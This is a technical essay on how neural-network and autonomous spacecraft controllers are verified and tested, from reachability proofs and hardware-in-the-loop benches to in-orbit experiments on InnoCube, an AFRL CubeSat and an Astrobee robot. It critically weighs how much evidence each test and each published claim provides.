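A neural network controller has no locks or sleeping tasks to model. Its difficulty lies in numbers that vary continuously, so engineers cannot list its states one by one. They work with whole sets of states instead. Let R₀ be the set of states from which a spacecraft might start, π(x) the thrust that the network commands in state x, and f(x, u) the state one step later under thrust u. The reachable sets are then:

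Rₖ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x)) : x ∈ Rₖ }

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. Exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so verification tools calculate a larger set that is certain to contain each one. If the larger sets contain no unsafe states, the proof succeeds. Otherwise, the controller may be unsafe, or the estimate may be too loose.

Loose bounds arise even in a tiny network. Suppose the output is max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) for x between 0 and 2. The first term ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so a tool that bounds them separately gives an output range of −1 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because both terms depend on the same x. When a tool feeds one step's bounds into the next, such errors can build up. If each step widened the set by 5 per cent more than necessary, the set would be about seven times too wide after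 40 steps and 16 million times too wide after 340.

A docking problem from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, shows the size of problem these tools are tested on. The chaser moves in a plane under the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, so its state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. It starts roughly 100 to 150 metres from its partner, and a network chooses its thrust once a second. At distance d, its speed must not exceed 0.2 + 2ωd metres per second, where ω is the partner's angular speed, or about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. In the version set in the early 2020s, competitors had to prove that the chaser would obey this limit for 40 seconds. Even at the maximum allowed speed, the chaser would need nearly six minutes to cover 100 metres, so the required proof ends long before docking.

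Engineers can tighten the estimates by dividing the starting set into smaller boxes and checking each one. Dividing the range of each of the four numbers into ten gives 10,000 boxes, which would take ten seconds to check at a millisecond each. A spacecraft that also moves out of the plane and rotates needs at least 12 numbers, and the same division gives a trillion boxes, which would take about 32 years. Exact methods have a different limit because they treat each region of a network's inputs separately. For the layer of 100 neurons in the code coverage example, there could be up to 28 billion combinations of regions over two steps. Real networks usually have far fewer, but the maximum multiplies with each step.

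Engineers may be able to avoid long horizons with the same kind of argument as the theorem-proving one about sleeping tasks. If they can find a set of safe states that the controller never leaves in a single step, they have covered all later steps too. For docking, they could try the set of all states within the speed limit. But the network would have to keep the spacecraft within that set from every state in it, including states that training rarely visited, and a single command that broke the speed limit would defeat the proof.

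### The Gateway lunar station

NASA designed Gateway, a space station that would orbit the Moon, to control itself for long periods. Its control software is a hierarchy distributed across the station. In *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems*, Badger (2026) says that this control depends strongly on every level behaving correctly, and that the usual tests of mission scenarios and some edge cases need to be supplemented.

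The designers therefore built assume-guarantee contracts into the software. Each part guarantees certain behaviour as long as the parts around it meet stated conditions. For example, a power system might guarantee to supply a module within ten seconds if the requested load stays below a set limit. Engineers can then verify the power system alone and rely on its guarantee when they check the rest of the station, without building one enormous model.

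Contracts that depend on each other in a circle can leave a system stuck. Suppose each of two modules is guaranteed to act once the other has acted. Both contracts can hold while neither module ever acts, much like Remote Agent's two sleeping tasks. The proof must also show that at least one module will act without waiting for the other.

Badger also describes a plan to use model checking during operations to work out how the station might behave after a given instruction from the ground. This would help operators who no longer send step-by-step commands, but the model would have to be kept up to date with the station's condition, including any broken equipment. Gateway may not fly as designed. The White House proposed ending the programme in May 2025, although Congress approved funding for it that July.

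### A property of a model, under assumptions

A proof establishes that a model has a stated property under stated assumptions. Somebody has to translate the property from ordinary language, which can take a lot of judgement. For *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) collected 116 requirements from publications on space missions and wrote them in the restricted English of FRET, a NASA tool that converts such sentences into temporal logic. The original requirements often left out timing, so the researchers mostly inferred it from what they knew of the mission.

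One requirement for the Perseverance landing called for the parachute to open, using the spacecraft's estimated position, once its speed was safe. The formal version opens the parachute when a distance falls to a threshold, with no condition on speed, so a controller could satisfy it and still open the parachute while travelling too fast. Another formal requirement is meant to keep a small free-flying satellite inside a two-metre cube, but it only requires x, y and z each to be less than 2. Unless the coordinates can't be negative, the satellite could leave through the opposite sides. Both translations were made to study common patterns of requirement, not to fly a mission, but a model checker would accept either as written.

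Assumptions about hardware can fail too. Cardoso and colleagues describe Robonaut2, a humanoid robot that worked on the International Space Station after formal verification. Its control system could not distinguish a fault in the joint sensors from a high twisting force, so it froze for safety and waited for instructions from Houston. Researchers later built monitors small enough for the robot's limited computer, and in tests on Robonaut2 hardware these distinguished between the faults as they happened.

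## Tests on flight computers and hardware, and how well they predicted flight

A simulation or a proof relies on a description of the spacecraft's computer, wheels and sensors, and that description may be wrong. In ground tests, engineers replace parts of it with real equipment. This makes each run slower and more expensive, so a team that simulates thousands of flights may test only a handful on hardware.

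### What each ground stage adds

| Stage | Real | Usually still simulated | Problems it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-in-the-loop | Flight computer | Sensors, actuators and motion | Late outputs, mismatched messages, poor decisions over time |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also control boards, sensors or actuators | The spacecraft's motion | Delays, noise, faulty connections between parts |
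| Robotic emulation | Physical motion | The orbit | Sensitivity to disturbances, trouble with cameras or contact |
| Human-in-the-loop | The operator and the controls | The spacecraft | Confusing displays, clumsy handovers |

In a processor-in-the-loop test, the controller runs on the flight computer while another computer simulates the spacecraft. The simulator sends a reading in the format of real telemetry, the controller chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the result before sending the next reading. Hobbs and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that traditional processor tests may measure only speed and memory use, which are weak evidence of the quality of the decisions.

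Speed matters because processors that resist radiation well are often a decade or more behind those used on the ground. Engineers on the Air Force programme that Hobbs and colleagues described in 2025 timed its satellite inspection networks on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors. The longest run they observed took well under 2 milliseconds, while a controller that acts ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each action. They did not report times for slower, radiation-hardened processors. In *LeLaR* (2025), an experiment in which a neural network controlled a small satellite's reaction wheels, the network needed about 38 milliseconds on board but only had to act once a second. For networks this small, timing problems seem more likely to come from the messages between programs, or from the spacecraft's own slow response, than from the network's arithmetic.

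Hardware-in-the-loop tests include real parts, which may not work as expected. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) reports that LeLaR's wheels sometimes took up to about 20 seconds to start turning in orbit, so the network could send 20 commands before the first had any effect. A bench test with the same wheels might have revealed the delay before launch, whereas a simulation would include it only if someone had thought to model it.

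Robotic emulation physically reproduces a satellite's motion. An air bearing supports a satellite mock-up with very little friction, so that real reaction wheels can turn it. Drones and robotic arms instead follow the path of a simulated satellite, usually scaled down. At a scale of 1,000 to 1, a drone that strays by one centimetre puts the simulated satellite ten metres off course. Laboratories can also compress time. If an hour in orbit takes a minute in the laboratory, a half-second lag in the drone becomes a 30-second lag in the simulated orbit. A controller that works despite such errors is reasonably robust, although thrusters make different errors from drones.

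The Air Force team first gave its network simulated data, so the drones only displayed the network's decisions. It then gave the network measurements of the drones' actual motion, and the network stayed on task and within its safety limits. But software still calculated the orbits that the drones imitated, so the flights could not have exposed a mistake in the orbital model. Other facilities, such as granite slabs and water tanks, are useful for studying contact between two vehicles, which is hard to predict when both can move freely.

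Human-in-the-loop tests put an operator at the controls to measure workload and grasp of the situation, and to try out ways of passing control between operator and software. Hobbs and colleagues recommend starting with early prototypes, while the results can still change the design. In the Air Force laboratory, operators could switch networks during a test and change, reorder or turn off safety limits, and the team showed that the spacecraft software responded to these changes. The team's planned study with experienced operators should test mistakes as well as intended use, such as turning off the wrong safety limit.

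Researchers at Georgia Tech had a person steer a test platform with a joystick to supply unsafe commands, while runtime assurance software kept the platform's sensor out of a forbidden cone. This is a good test of the safety software because a person can try commands that a well-trained network would rarely produce.

### Replayed data and closed loops

A tester can replay recorded data to check that software accepts its inputs and responds in time. Because the recorded data do not change in response to the software's outputs, a replay cannot show whether a series of outputs works.

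Suppose a satellite needs 70 seconds to complete a large turn and stop wobbling, but its controller picks a new direction every 30 seconds. In a replay, the readings come from a flight in which the satellite settled normally, so each command looks reasonable. In a closed loop, the second command arrives while the satellite is still turning, and the third responds to a wobble that the second made worse. A tester who examined each command separately would miss the fault, which is that the interval between commands is too short.

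### The CubeSat campaign

Hobbs and colleagues found a timing problem of this kind in their 2026 campaign on a six-unit (6U) CubeSat in low Earth orbit. The satellite's neural network chose directions, called waypoints, and the satellite's ordinary attitude control system carried out the turns. LeLaR's network instead commanded the reaction wheels directly. A waypoint network should be easier to move from simulation to flight, because the conventional control system beneath it can correct for many small differences between real and simulated wheels.

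The team trained and stress-tested the network on a textbook-level model, then ran a more detailed model in Basilisk, an open-source spacecraft simulator. In the processor tests, the network ran on the spacecraft's processor and exchanged messages with Basilisk on a separate computer. The hardware tests added a duplicate of the satellite's attitude control board, which received the network's commands and drove a set of reaction wheels. The board sent data back to the simulator, which calculated the satellite's motion. The team did not measure the wheels' torque, so it might have missed a wheel that turned at the right speed but delivered too little torque. It skipped robotic emulation, mainly because the network did not use a camera or other perception.

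Before the flight, the team ran thousands of textbook-level simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. The processor tests showed that the network was sending waypoints too often for the satellite to settle between turns, so the team reduced the frequency. The team also found an error in the waypoint calculation through these tests. Hobbs and colleagues don't explain why the earlier simulations missed these problems. One possible reason is that the processor tests were the first to run the complete chain of code, from network to flight command.

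Ten tests are plenty for finding a fault that affects most runs, but not for finding a rare one.

| Share of runs the fault affects | Chance of seeing it in ten runs | Chance of seeing it in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 65% | 57% |
| 1% | 10% | 8% |

By the formula in the simulation section, if all ten processor runs had been independent and successful, they would have supported a success rate of at least about 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.05 to the power of 1/10 is 0.74. Eight such hardware runs would have supported about 69 per cent. The actual evidence is weaker, because the team changed the design after some of the processor tests, so the ten runs did not all test the same controller. Hobbs and colleagues also don't report how many runs passed.

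It would take 299 runs without a failure to show a 99 per cent success rate. If each run lasted a full orbit of about 95 minutes in real time, they would occupy the bench continuously for about 20 days. That is a long time on shared equipment, though perhaps justified for a mission with more at stake.

The better argument for running only a few hardware tests is that the thousands of simulations measure how often the controller fails, and the hardware tests check that the simulation is realistic. Hobbs and colleagues now recommend deliberately dividing the testing this way, with quick iteration in simple simulations, focused processor tests, and hardware tests for high-risk scenarios or final designs. The argument depends on how closely the simulations match real flight.

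### How closely the ground tests matched the flight

In orbit, the network kept the sensor pointed near its target until the Sun approached, then turned it away. Hobbs and colleagues compared the flight with a textbook simulation, a processor test and a hardware test. The satellite's orientation in flight typically differed from the test results by less than 5 degrees, and its rotation rates largely matched. The researchers conclude that "ground-based testing can accurately predict on-orbit behavior".

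However, they made these comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. This is a sensible way to check a model, because starting the simulation with the wrong orientation or spin would make the results differ even if the model were perfect. But it shows that the team could reproduce a flight it had already seen, which is easier than predicting one. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that an exact prediction was nearly impossible, because nobody could know the starting conditions precisely days or weeks ahead. They say that pre-flight tests are mainly useful for showing trends and the expected range of performance. A team could test that claim by simulating many plausible starting conditions before launch, then checking whether the flight stayed within the range of results. Hobbs and colleagues don't present such a comparison.

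The largest differences occurred while the satellite was settling after big turns. The timing problem in the processor tests also involved settling, so the team had to choose the new interval between commands using the part of the simulation that turned out to be least accurate. The choice seems to have worked, but a mission with less time to spare between commands would need a better model of settling.

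A 5-degree difference could also matter near the Sun limit. A satellite that stays at least 47 degrees from the Sun in a ground test might come within 42 degrees in flight and break the 45-degree requirement. The scenario included a buffer around the sensor's field of view, so a small breach would probably not have harmed the sensor. A docking controller may have much less room for error.

The textbook simulation matched the flight closely, as did the processor and hardware tests. For this task, then, real hardware seems to have been more useful for catching mistakes in how the parts worked together than for making the forecast more accurate. The satellite was healthy and its motion was slow and well understood, so these results are weak evidence of how a textbook model would perform with a failing wheel or during contact with another spacecraft.

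### The watchdog's warning and the Air Force's announcement

The team also tested a watchdog, an onboard monitor that estimates whether a controller is likely to keep meeting its requirements. Engineers fitted it to results from the medium-fidelity simulation, then ran it on flight data. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the satellite moved more than 30 degrees from its target to avoid the Sun. The watchdog's estimate of the network's performance had started to fall about 350 seconds earlier. The watchdog also correctly classified the situation as similar to those in its simulated data.

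The result is encouraging because a monitor fitted only to simulation worked on real data. But the difficulty was predictable. The Sun's direction relative to the satellite's path changes steadily during each orbit, by up to about 22 degrees in 350 seconds, so an ordinary program that knew the orbit could have calculated when the two pointing requirements would conflict. A warning of something no calculation could foresee, such as a wheel starting to fail, would be more impressive. The rate of false alarms also can't be estimated from a single event.

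The Air Force Research Laboratory announced on 28 July 2026 that a neural network had controlled a CubeSat's orientation without human intervention during a single orbit (AFRL, 2026). This is almost certainly the flight that Hobbs describes. Both accounts describe a network trained by reinforcement learning that pointed a CubeSat while avoiding a hazard, with a watchdog and runtime assurance (also called guardrails). Several of Hobbs's co-authors work for the laboratory or support its programmes. But neither account refers to the other, and AFRL does not give the satellite's size or identify the hazard as the Sun, so the match is not confirmed.

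AFRL reports that the watchdog and guardrails ran in shadow mode, so they could not intervene. The new network was in control, whereas new software normally runs in shadow mode while a trusted system stays in control. Hobbs and colleagues list intervention during flight among the framework's benefits, but leave analysis of the guardrails' performance to future work.

Running a guardrail in shadow mode has the same weakness as replaying data. The first time the guardrail would change a command, engineers can judge whether its choice looks sensible. But the satellite still follows the network's command, so every later reading comes from a path that the guardrail would have avoided. Engineers can count unnecessary interventions, but they cannot see whether the guardrail would have kept the satellite safe. AFRL says that the foundations of neural network control are "now proven in orbit". The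 flight showed that a network could point a satellite for part of a day, but not whether the onboard safety systems could have stopped a bad command.

### Testing with faults

Neither the hardware tests nor the published flight results included fault injection, in which a tester causes a failure on purpose and watches how the whole system responds. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers could add faulty sensors and actuators to their hardware bench but had not yet done so. Many faults don't need special hardware, because in a processor test the simulator can freeze a sensor reading, weaken a wheel or drop a message. Dropped messages would have been a good place to start, since Remote Agent's team knew in 1999 that its software was vulnerable to them. Testing ten faults, each at three points in the orbit and two levels of severity, would take 60 runs, or about four days at one orbit per run.

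*Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control With a Reaction Wheel Hardware-In-the-Loop Platform* (2025) describes a controller that estimates the health of a satellite's reaction wheels in flight and adapts to any loss. The researchers ran it on an embedded computer with physical reaction wheels and induced a failure. They report that it performed well despite noisy measurements, and plan to test it next on an air bearing. The wheels on the bench did not turn a real body, so the air-bearing test will be the first check of how such a failure affects physical motion.

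*Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy* (Prokop, Dorney and colleagues) describes two NASA programs that had more extensive off-nominal tests. Engineers tested AEGIS, the rock-selection software, with images that contained no rocks, and on a full rover in a Mars-like sandbox. AEGIS must not point the camera at the Sun or fire the rover's laser at the rover, so even this low-risk science tool needed tests that it would reject such actions.

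Orion, NASA's crew capsule, has a program that works out its position from pictures of the Earth or Moon if it loses contact with the ground. The program has 8,800 lines of flight code, and engineers wrote 35,400 lines of test code for it. They ran 16,618 verification cases under normal conditions and 1,935 under abnormal ones, about a tenth of the total. Nearly all the images were synthetic, but the final validation used real ones from the uncrewed Artemis I flight. Engineers ran far more cases for Orion than in the CubeSat campaign, but each Orion case could be a single image with a known answer, while a pointing test has to run long enough for one decision to affect the next.

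### Thirty thousand ways to fail

Testers of a complicated vehicle cannot try every failure. NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket that launched Artemis I, uses onboard software to detect and respond to failures, because an engine problem can spread faster than people can react. The software can switch to a spare part, shut down an engine safely or trigger a crew escape. According to Prokop and colleagues, it has more than 200 algorithms, and engineers had to consider more than 1,600 failure scenarios and 30,000 failure modes, the ways individual parts can fail.

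The rocket's core stage fires for about eight minutes. Running each failure mode once in real time would take 4,000 hours, or over five months of continuous testing, and would test each failure at only one moment in the flight. Testing every pair of failure modes would take nearly 7,000 years. NASA therefore divided the work.

| Where | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| State analysis model | The algorithms' logic as a set of states | Early checks of the logic |
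| Vehicle management testbed | Prototype algorithms with suppliers' physical models of the rocket | Checking that algorithms detect failures and cause no new ones |
| Software Development Facility | The flight software | Formal tests |
| Systems Integration Laboratory | Flight software with the rocket's electronics | Formal tests, including normal flights |
| Analysis of failure scenarios | Estimates and expert judgement | Deciding whether each algorithm is needed and performs well enough |

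Every algorithm went through the first four, so NASA tested all the responses on hardware, though not every failure. It relied on analysis to judge how well the responses work across the full range of failures. This division is reasonable, but it makes the quality of the analysis at least as important as the number of tests.

*A Vehicle Management End-to-End Testing and Analysis Platform* (Trevino, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) explains why the physical models came before the formal tests. Failures found late cost much more to fix, and early tests on an ordinary computer avoid the scheduling limits of the flight processor. The team wanted to know whether each algorithm missed real failures or reported failures that had not happened, because a missed engine failure can kill the crew and a false alarm can end a healthy mission.

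Making one of the two errors less likely tends to make the other more likely. For example, a pressure monitor might take ten readings a second during an eight-minute ascent, or 4,800 in all, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being falsely low. If one low reading triggers an abort, the monitor will almost certainly end a healthy flight. If the monitor waits for three low readings in a row, the chance falls to about one in 200,000, but it responds to a real drop in pressure a fifth of a second later. These figures assume that false readings are independent, but a frozen sensor can stay low for the rest of the flight. Testers therefore have to inject isolated false readings, frozen sensors and real drops in pressure.

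The cheap state model was useful well before the hardware laboratory had finished its work. *Modeling in the Stateflow Environment to Support Launch Vehicle Verification Testing* (Trevino, Berg and colleagues, 2016) classifies 55 per cent of the findings from the modelling as editorial, 30 per cent as questions about how to interpret the logic and 15 per cent as changes to the logic. The team had also run 45 per cent of the hardware laboratory's test cases, apparently on the state model, and 27 per cent had passed. The paper doesn't explain whether the failures came from the algorithms, the model or the test cases, so the low pass rate doesn't measure the rocket's reliability, but it does show how much checking the tests themselves can need.

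The hardware laboratory combined electronics from the boosters, engines and core stage, but a full test of the core stage's electronics with a working stage had to wait for an engine firing in Mississippi, according to NASASpaceflight's *SLS flight software and avionics in “run for record” testing* (2019). That firing, in January 2021, lasted 67.7 seconds instead of the planned eight minutes, and NASA had needed at least two minutes (Sloss, 2021, *NASA SLS Core Stage aborts high-stakes Green Run static fire*).

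Aviation Week's *SLS Hot Fire Abort Traced To Test Configuration* reports NASA's explanation that conservative test limits had caused an early but orderly shutdown. Caution made sense because NASA intended to fly the stage it was testing. But a monitor's limits need testing as much as its logic does, since a monitor that works as designed can still shut down a healthy engine.

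## Experiments in orbit

Ground tests reproduce only the flight conditions that engineers choose to include. In orbit, the spacecraft's magnetism, temperature swings, imperfect parts and radio schedule all affect the software at once, including in ways that nobody thought to simulate. But a flight experiment gives unproven software control of a working spacecraft, with nobody there to switch it off.

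Engineers can make a failure in orbit survivable by testing the software on a function that operators can take back without lasting harm, such as pointing. They can also limit how long the software has control and keep a simpler program on board to take over if something looks wrong. But each precaution removes some of the conditions the software would meet in regular service.

### A satellite that could afford to tumble

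Universities in Würzburg and Berlin built InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that reached orbit in January 2025. It later hosted LeLaR, an experiment in which a neural network commands the reaction wheels directly. The Würzburg team uploaded the network as a file, and operators can store several of these files on board and switch between them.

*LeLaR* describes a safety cage modelled on the one in the ECSS handbook. The team mainly worried that a faulty controller would spin the satellite, InnoCube, faster than 20 degrees per second, which could strain its flexible antennas, weaken the radio link and reduce solar power. A monitor therefore runs alongside the controller and compares sensor and wheel readings with limits that operators can change by radio. If a reading exceeds its limit, the monitor turns the controller off and lets the satellite drift. InnoCube has solar panels on every long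 side, so its battery can stay charged even while it tumbles.

The cage also caps the speed of the wheels, which limits the damage whatever the network commands. At first the cap was 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for two wheels and 500 for the third, which turns the satellite about its long axis. The published inertias of the wheels and satellite imply that a satellite starting at rest with its wheels stopped could reach at most about 8 degrees per second on the first two axes and 17 on the third. The team later raised the caps to 1,500 and 700 rpm, which allows about 24 degrees per second around the long axis, so protection on that axis then depended on the monitor working.

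No experiment triggered the monitor. That is a good sign for the network, but it means the monitor's response was not tested in flight. The team could have tested it easily by setting the limit well below the speed of an ordinary turn and then commanding such a turn.

### Training, and what changed afterwards

The team trained the network entirely in simulation and varied the conditions from run to run, with the aim of making the real satellite look like another variation. It varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent on each axis and changed the orbit slightly. It also simulated 20 per cent more sensor noise than it had measured in a vacuum chamber.

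Shortly before launch, the team learned that the satellite's estimates of wheel speed are unreliable below about 350 rpm in either direction. The team added a second small network to control the magnetorquers, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, and trained it to keep the wheels near 500 rpm. But this takes more than 33 minutes. In the early months InnoCube could not run stored lists of commands, and operators had to control tests live during radio passes of at most 12 minutes. So the team flew only the wheel network, which meant using the wheels in the speed range it had tried to avoid.

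The first flight test was on 30 October 2025. The safety limits had become stricter since training, so the software clipped any command that exceeded them to the limit. The network took 114 seconds to settle within 1 degree of its target and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the test. The team then trained the network for another billion simulated steps with the new limits included. Much of the work before launch had concerned a two-part controller that never flew as designed.

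InnoCube was also more strongly magnetised than expected, which makes the Earth's field twist it. Cancelling the effect on one axis needed about 0.46 units of magnetic strength, but one set of magnetorquers supplies only about 0.35. The team decided against using the second set because that would have meant running both control computers at once. This left a shortfall of about 24 per cent, just within the 25 per cent error covered by the final training.

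The team had used flight data to refine the simulated satellite's inertia, magnetism and gyroscope error, so its claim of a transfer to orbit without any adjustment to real flight dynamics is a little too strong. It did deliberately leave the wheels' anomalous behaviour out of the simulation.

### Thirteen turns against the ordinary controller

Once InnoCube could run stored commands, the team allowed unsupervised experiments, limited to 15 minutes for safety and power reasons. In December 2025 the team flew two series of turns with the retrained network. It also flew both series with the satellite's ordinary controller, which sets the wheels' torque from the pointing error and the rate of turn. A turn counted as successful if the measured error on all three axes stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds.

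| | Network, simulated | Network in orbit | Ordinary controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated-turn series: successes | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Time to settle on the repeated 120-degree turn | 36–38 s | 44–96 s | 66–74 s when it succeeded |
| Varied-turn series: successes | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Time to settle on varied turns | 26–96 s | 52–124 s | 78 s and 134 s |

The network clearly met the target it was trained for. The comparison with the ordinary controller is weaker evidence, because engineers had tuned that controller by hand for jobs that could tolerate errors of 17 degrees or more. The ordinary controller succeeded on every turn once the team relaxed the threshold to 2 degrees, and its commands were smoother. *LeLaR* therefore presents the comparison as a reference rather than a contest.

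The settling times are more informative. In simulation, the 120-degree turn took almost exactly the same time on every attempt. In orbit, the six attempts took between 44 and 96 seconds, all outside the simulated range. The wheels probably caused much of the difference. In one earlier test, a wheel twice failed to respond to commands for several seconds and then jumped in speed, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle. With a 60-second limit, every simulated attempt would have passed, but four of the six in orbit would have failed.

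Thirteen successes in thirteen turns support a success rate of at least about 79 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but the supported rate is lower because six of the turns were the same. Problems that build up slowly also don't show up within the 15-minute limit. For example, a satellite's wheels gradually speed up as they absorb outside disturbances. The magnetorquer network is meant to slow them down again, and the team plans to test it in longer experiments.

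### Orientation from gyroscopes alone

InnoCube has no star tracker, the camera that most satellites that need precise pointing use to measure their orientation. It has Sun sensors and a magnetometer, but combining their readings did not give an accurate, continuous measurement. For LeLaR, the software therefore used only gyroscopes, which measure how fast the satellite is turning. It set a starting orientation at the beginning of each turn, then added up the measured rates to track the change.

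This evidence is enough to show that the controller is stable, how quickly it brings the measured error to zero and how much it wobbles afterwards. It also allows a reasonable comparison of two controllers that use the same gyroscopes. It cannot show that the satellite pointed at any particular place in the sky.

The data also cannot show gradual drift. A constant gyroscope error accumulates in the tracked orientation, so an error of 0.01 degrees per second would leave the satellite 1.2 degrees off after two minutes, even if the data showed perfect pointing. The controller uses the same faulty estimate, so it cannot correct this drift. The training simulation assumed typical gyroscope errors of 0.014 to 0.098 degrees per second, depending on the axis, which would add up to between 1.7 and 12 degrees over two minutes. The assumed errors include temperature drift that the team did not try to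 correct, and the flight gyroscopes may have been much better. The team calls its accuracy figures conservative because they include sensor noise and leftover gyroscope error. This is fair for random noise, which makes the measured wobble look worse, but steady drift makes the real pointing worse than the figures indicate.

An earlier European project, HOPAS (Hybrid Online Policy Adaptation Strategy), aimed to use a learned controller on OPS-SAT, an ESA CubeSat. Its network would only have corrected the commands of a conventional controller, which in principle is a more cautious design than LeLaR's. According to *LeLaR*, HOPAS's full closed-loop control was tested only in simulation and on the ground.

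### A flying robot inside the space station

Five months before LeLaR's first test, the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) used reinforcement learning to control an Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

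The network calculated a force and a torque from the robot's position and orientation errors and its speeds. It replaced only the part of the standard software that does this calculation, so the programs that located the robot and drove the fans stayed the same. During training, the team varied the target positions and, in some runs, the robot's mass. The team then tested the network in NASA's Astrobee simulator and on an identical robot floating on air bearings over a two-metre granite table, where it could slide and rotate but not rise or tilt.

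Under the network's control, the robot drifted sideways on the table and turned slightly when it should have moved straight, as it had in simulation. The network still met Astrobee's criteria for success. NRL took it to the station although it was less accurate than the standard controller. That was reasonable for an experiment meant to show that the method could work at all.

In its roughly seven minutes on 27 May 2025, the team completed eight manoeuvres, including an undocking, two 20-degree rotations and a half-metre move. The first docking attempt failed when the position error exceeded a preset limit and the robot automatically switched to its standard controller, which held it in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded during a loss of signal, when ground staff presumably could not have intervened.

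This failure may be the most useful result of the experiment, because a fallback worked in orbit on a fault that nobody had staged. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause but suspect that the robot misjudged its position because the station was moving. If so, the fallback was less independent than it appears, since the standard controller relies on the same position estimate. The fallback would then catch a bad decision by the network more reliably than a bad measurement.

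The Debrief's *US Navy Scientists Teach Zero-Gravity Robot to Fly in Space* reports that the robot undocked, manoeuvred and docked again over five minutes without any need for human assistance. No astronaut helped during the flight, but the article omits the failure and the operator's restart, which are the details that matter most in deciding how much supervision such a robot needs.

With one success in two attempts, the true docking success rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. The conditions were also forgiving, because air slows a drifting robot, whereas a satellite in vacuum keeps moving when its thrusters stop. Roxana Leontie of NRL told GovCIO Media (*NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*) that training had penalised high speeds, which further reduced the harm a collision could do.

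Reinforcement learning appeals to NRL because development is fast. *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (Winget, 2025) reports that three young scientists did the work in three months. Kenneth Stewart of NRL told GovCIO Media that there are no good ways to prove mathematically that such algorithms work correctly, and this proof is usually required before an algorithm can control a spacecraft. Training is fast, but without proofs more of the work shifts to testing, and opportunities to test on a spacecraft are rare.

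### A real satellite and a simulated partner

The practice approach to a simulated partner that Hobbs and colleagues proposed in 2022 is one step in a method that they borrowed from drone testing, called live-virtual-constructive testing. A constructive satellite exists only in a computer simulation. A virtual one is a physical stand-in on the ground, such as a drone or an air-bearing platform, and a live one is a real satellite in orbit. A project replaces the stand-ins step by step:

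1. Both satellites are simulated.
2. Ground equipment imitates how they interact.
3. A live satellite manoeuvres around a simulated or virtual partner, which its software treats as real.
4. Two live satellites stay far apart, but their software treats them as close. They might be 50 kilometres apart and behave as if the distance were one kilometre.
5. The two satellites fly close together.

The fourth step works because the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations include the speed at which the chaser moves ahead of its partner, but not its distance ahead. A chaser 50 kilometres ahead therefore responds to its thrusters much as it would at one kilometre. An offset in height would fail, because height does appear in the equations. The equations also treat the orbit as almost straight. Over 50 kilometres a low orbit curves about 180 metres away from a straight line, so the software that applies the offset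 has to correct for the curve.

The extra distance gives operators more time to stop a mistaken approach. At one metre per second, a chaser would take nearly 14 hours to cover 50 kilometres, long enough for operators to notice the error and stop it on a later radio pass. It would take only 17 minutes to cover one kilometre.

However, a camera sees a partner 50 kilometres away as little more than a point of light, so a computer has to supply the close-up view. The test also leaves out thruster exhaust hitting the partner, shadows across the docking port and physical contact. The spacecraft would face all of these for the first time at the fifth step, which Hobbs and colleagues would allow "when enough confidence is gained", without giving a figure. Reducing the real separation in stages would be safer. Engineers could switch from simulated images to the real camera as soon as it can make out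 the partner, while there is still room to retreat.

### Two companies' plans and claims

Shield AI (2026), an American defence company, announced a test in August in which its Hivemind software ran on a real NOVI Space satellite leading five simulated ones. Hivemind balanced imaging requests against battery charge, pointing and the spacecraft's health. SAFE, a program from the simulation company Sedaro, checked Hivemind's commands using an onboard model of the satellite. Sedaro had already announced a test of SAFE on a NOVI satellite in April 2025.

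Shield AI reports that the satellite carried out 189 commands in 24 hours, all generated by Hivemind and approved by SAFE. The company does not say how many commands SAFE rejected. If SAFE rejected none, the test provided little evidence that it can stop a bad command, and if it rejected hundreds, Hivemind needed a lot of correcting. In a second experiment, SAFE and Sedaro's simulators reportedly raised the rate at which the satellite started contacts through the Iridium network by 8 percentage points, but the announcement gives neither the original rate nor the number of attempts.

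AstroForge, which hopes to mine asteroids, plans to run its autonomy system, Solo, in shadow mode on an asteroid flyby. The company's *DeepSpace-2* describes a 200-kilogram spacecraft that will fly past the asteroid and photograph it, with launch due in the last quarter of 2026. In 2027, AstroForge plans to launch Autonomy-1, which it says will be the first mission to do everything after separation from the rocket "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). The company has little flight experience. Aerospace America, AIAA's magazine, reports that it lost its first asteroid spacecraft, Odin, to a communications failure about a day after launch in February 2025.

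Shadow mode on DeepSpace-2 can show how often Solo disagrees with the operators but, as with AFRL's guardrails, not what would have happened if its own decisions had been carried out. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) sets out a more gradual path for a learned program that decides when a CubeSat should charge its battery, slow its wheels or drift. After tests on a simulated satellite and on ground hardware, the program runs on the real satellite without authority to command it. Next, it recommends actions and a person approves each one. Finally, it acts alone, but only within types of action that people have approved in advance. Whitney and Melville had carried out the stages up to and including running without authority, and left the last two for future work.

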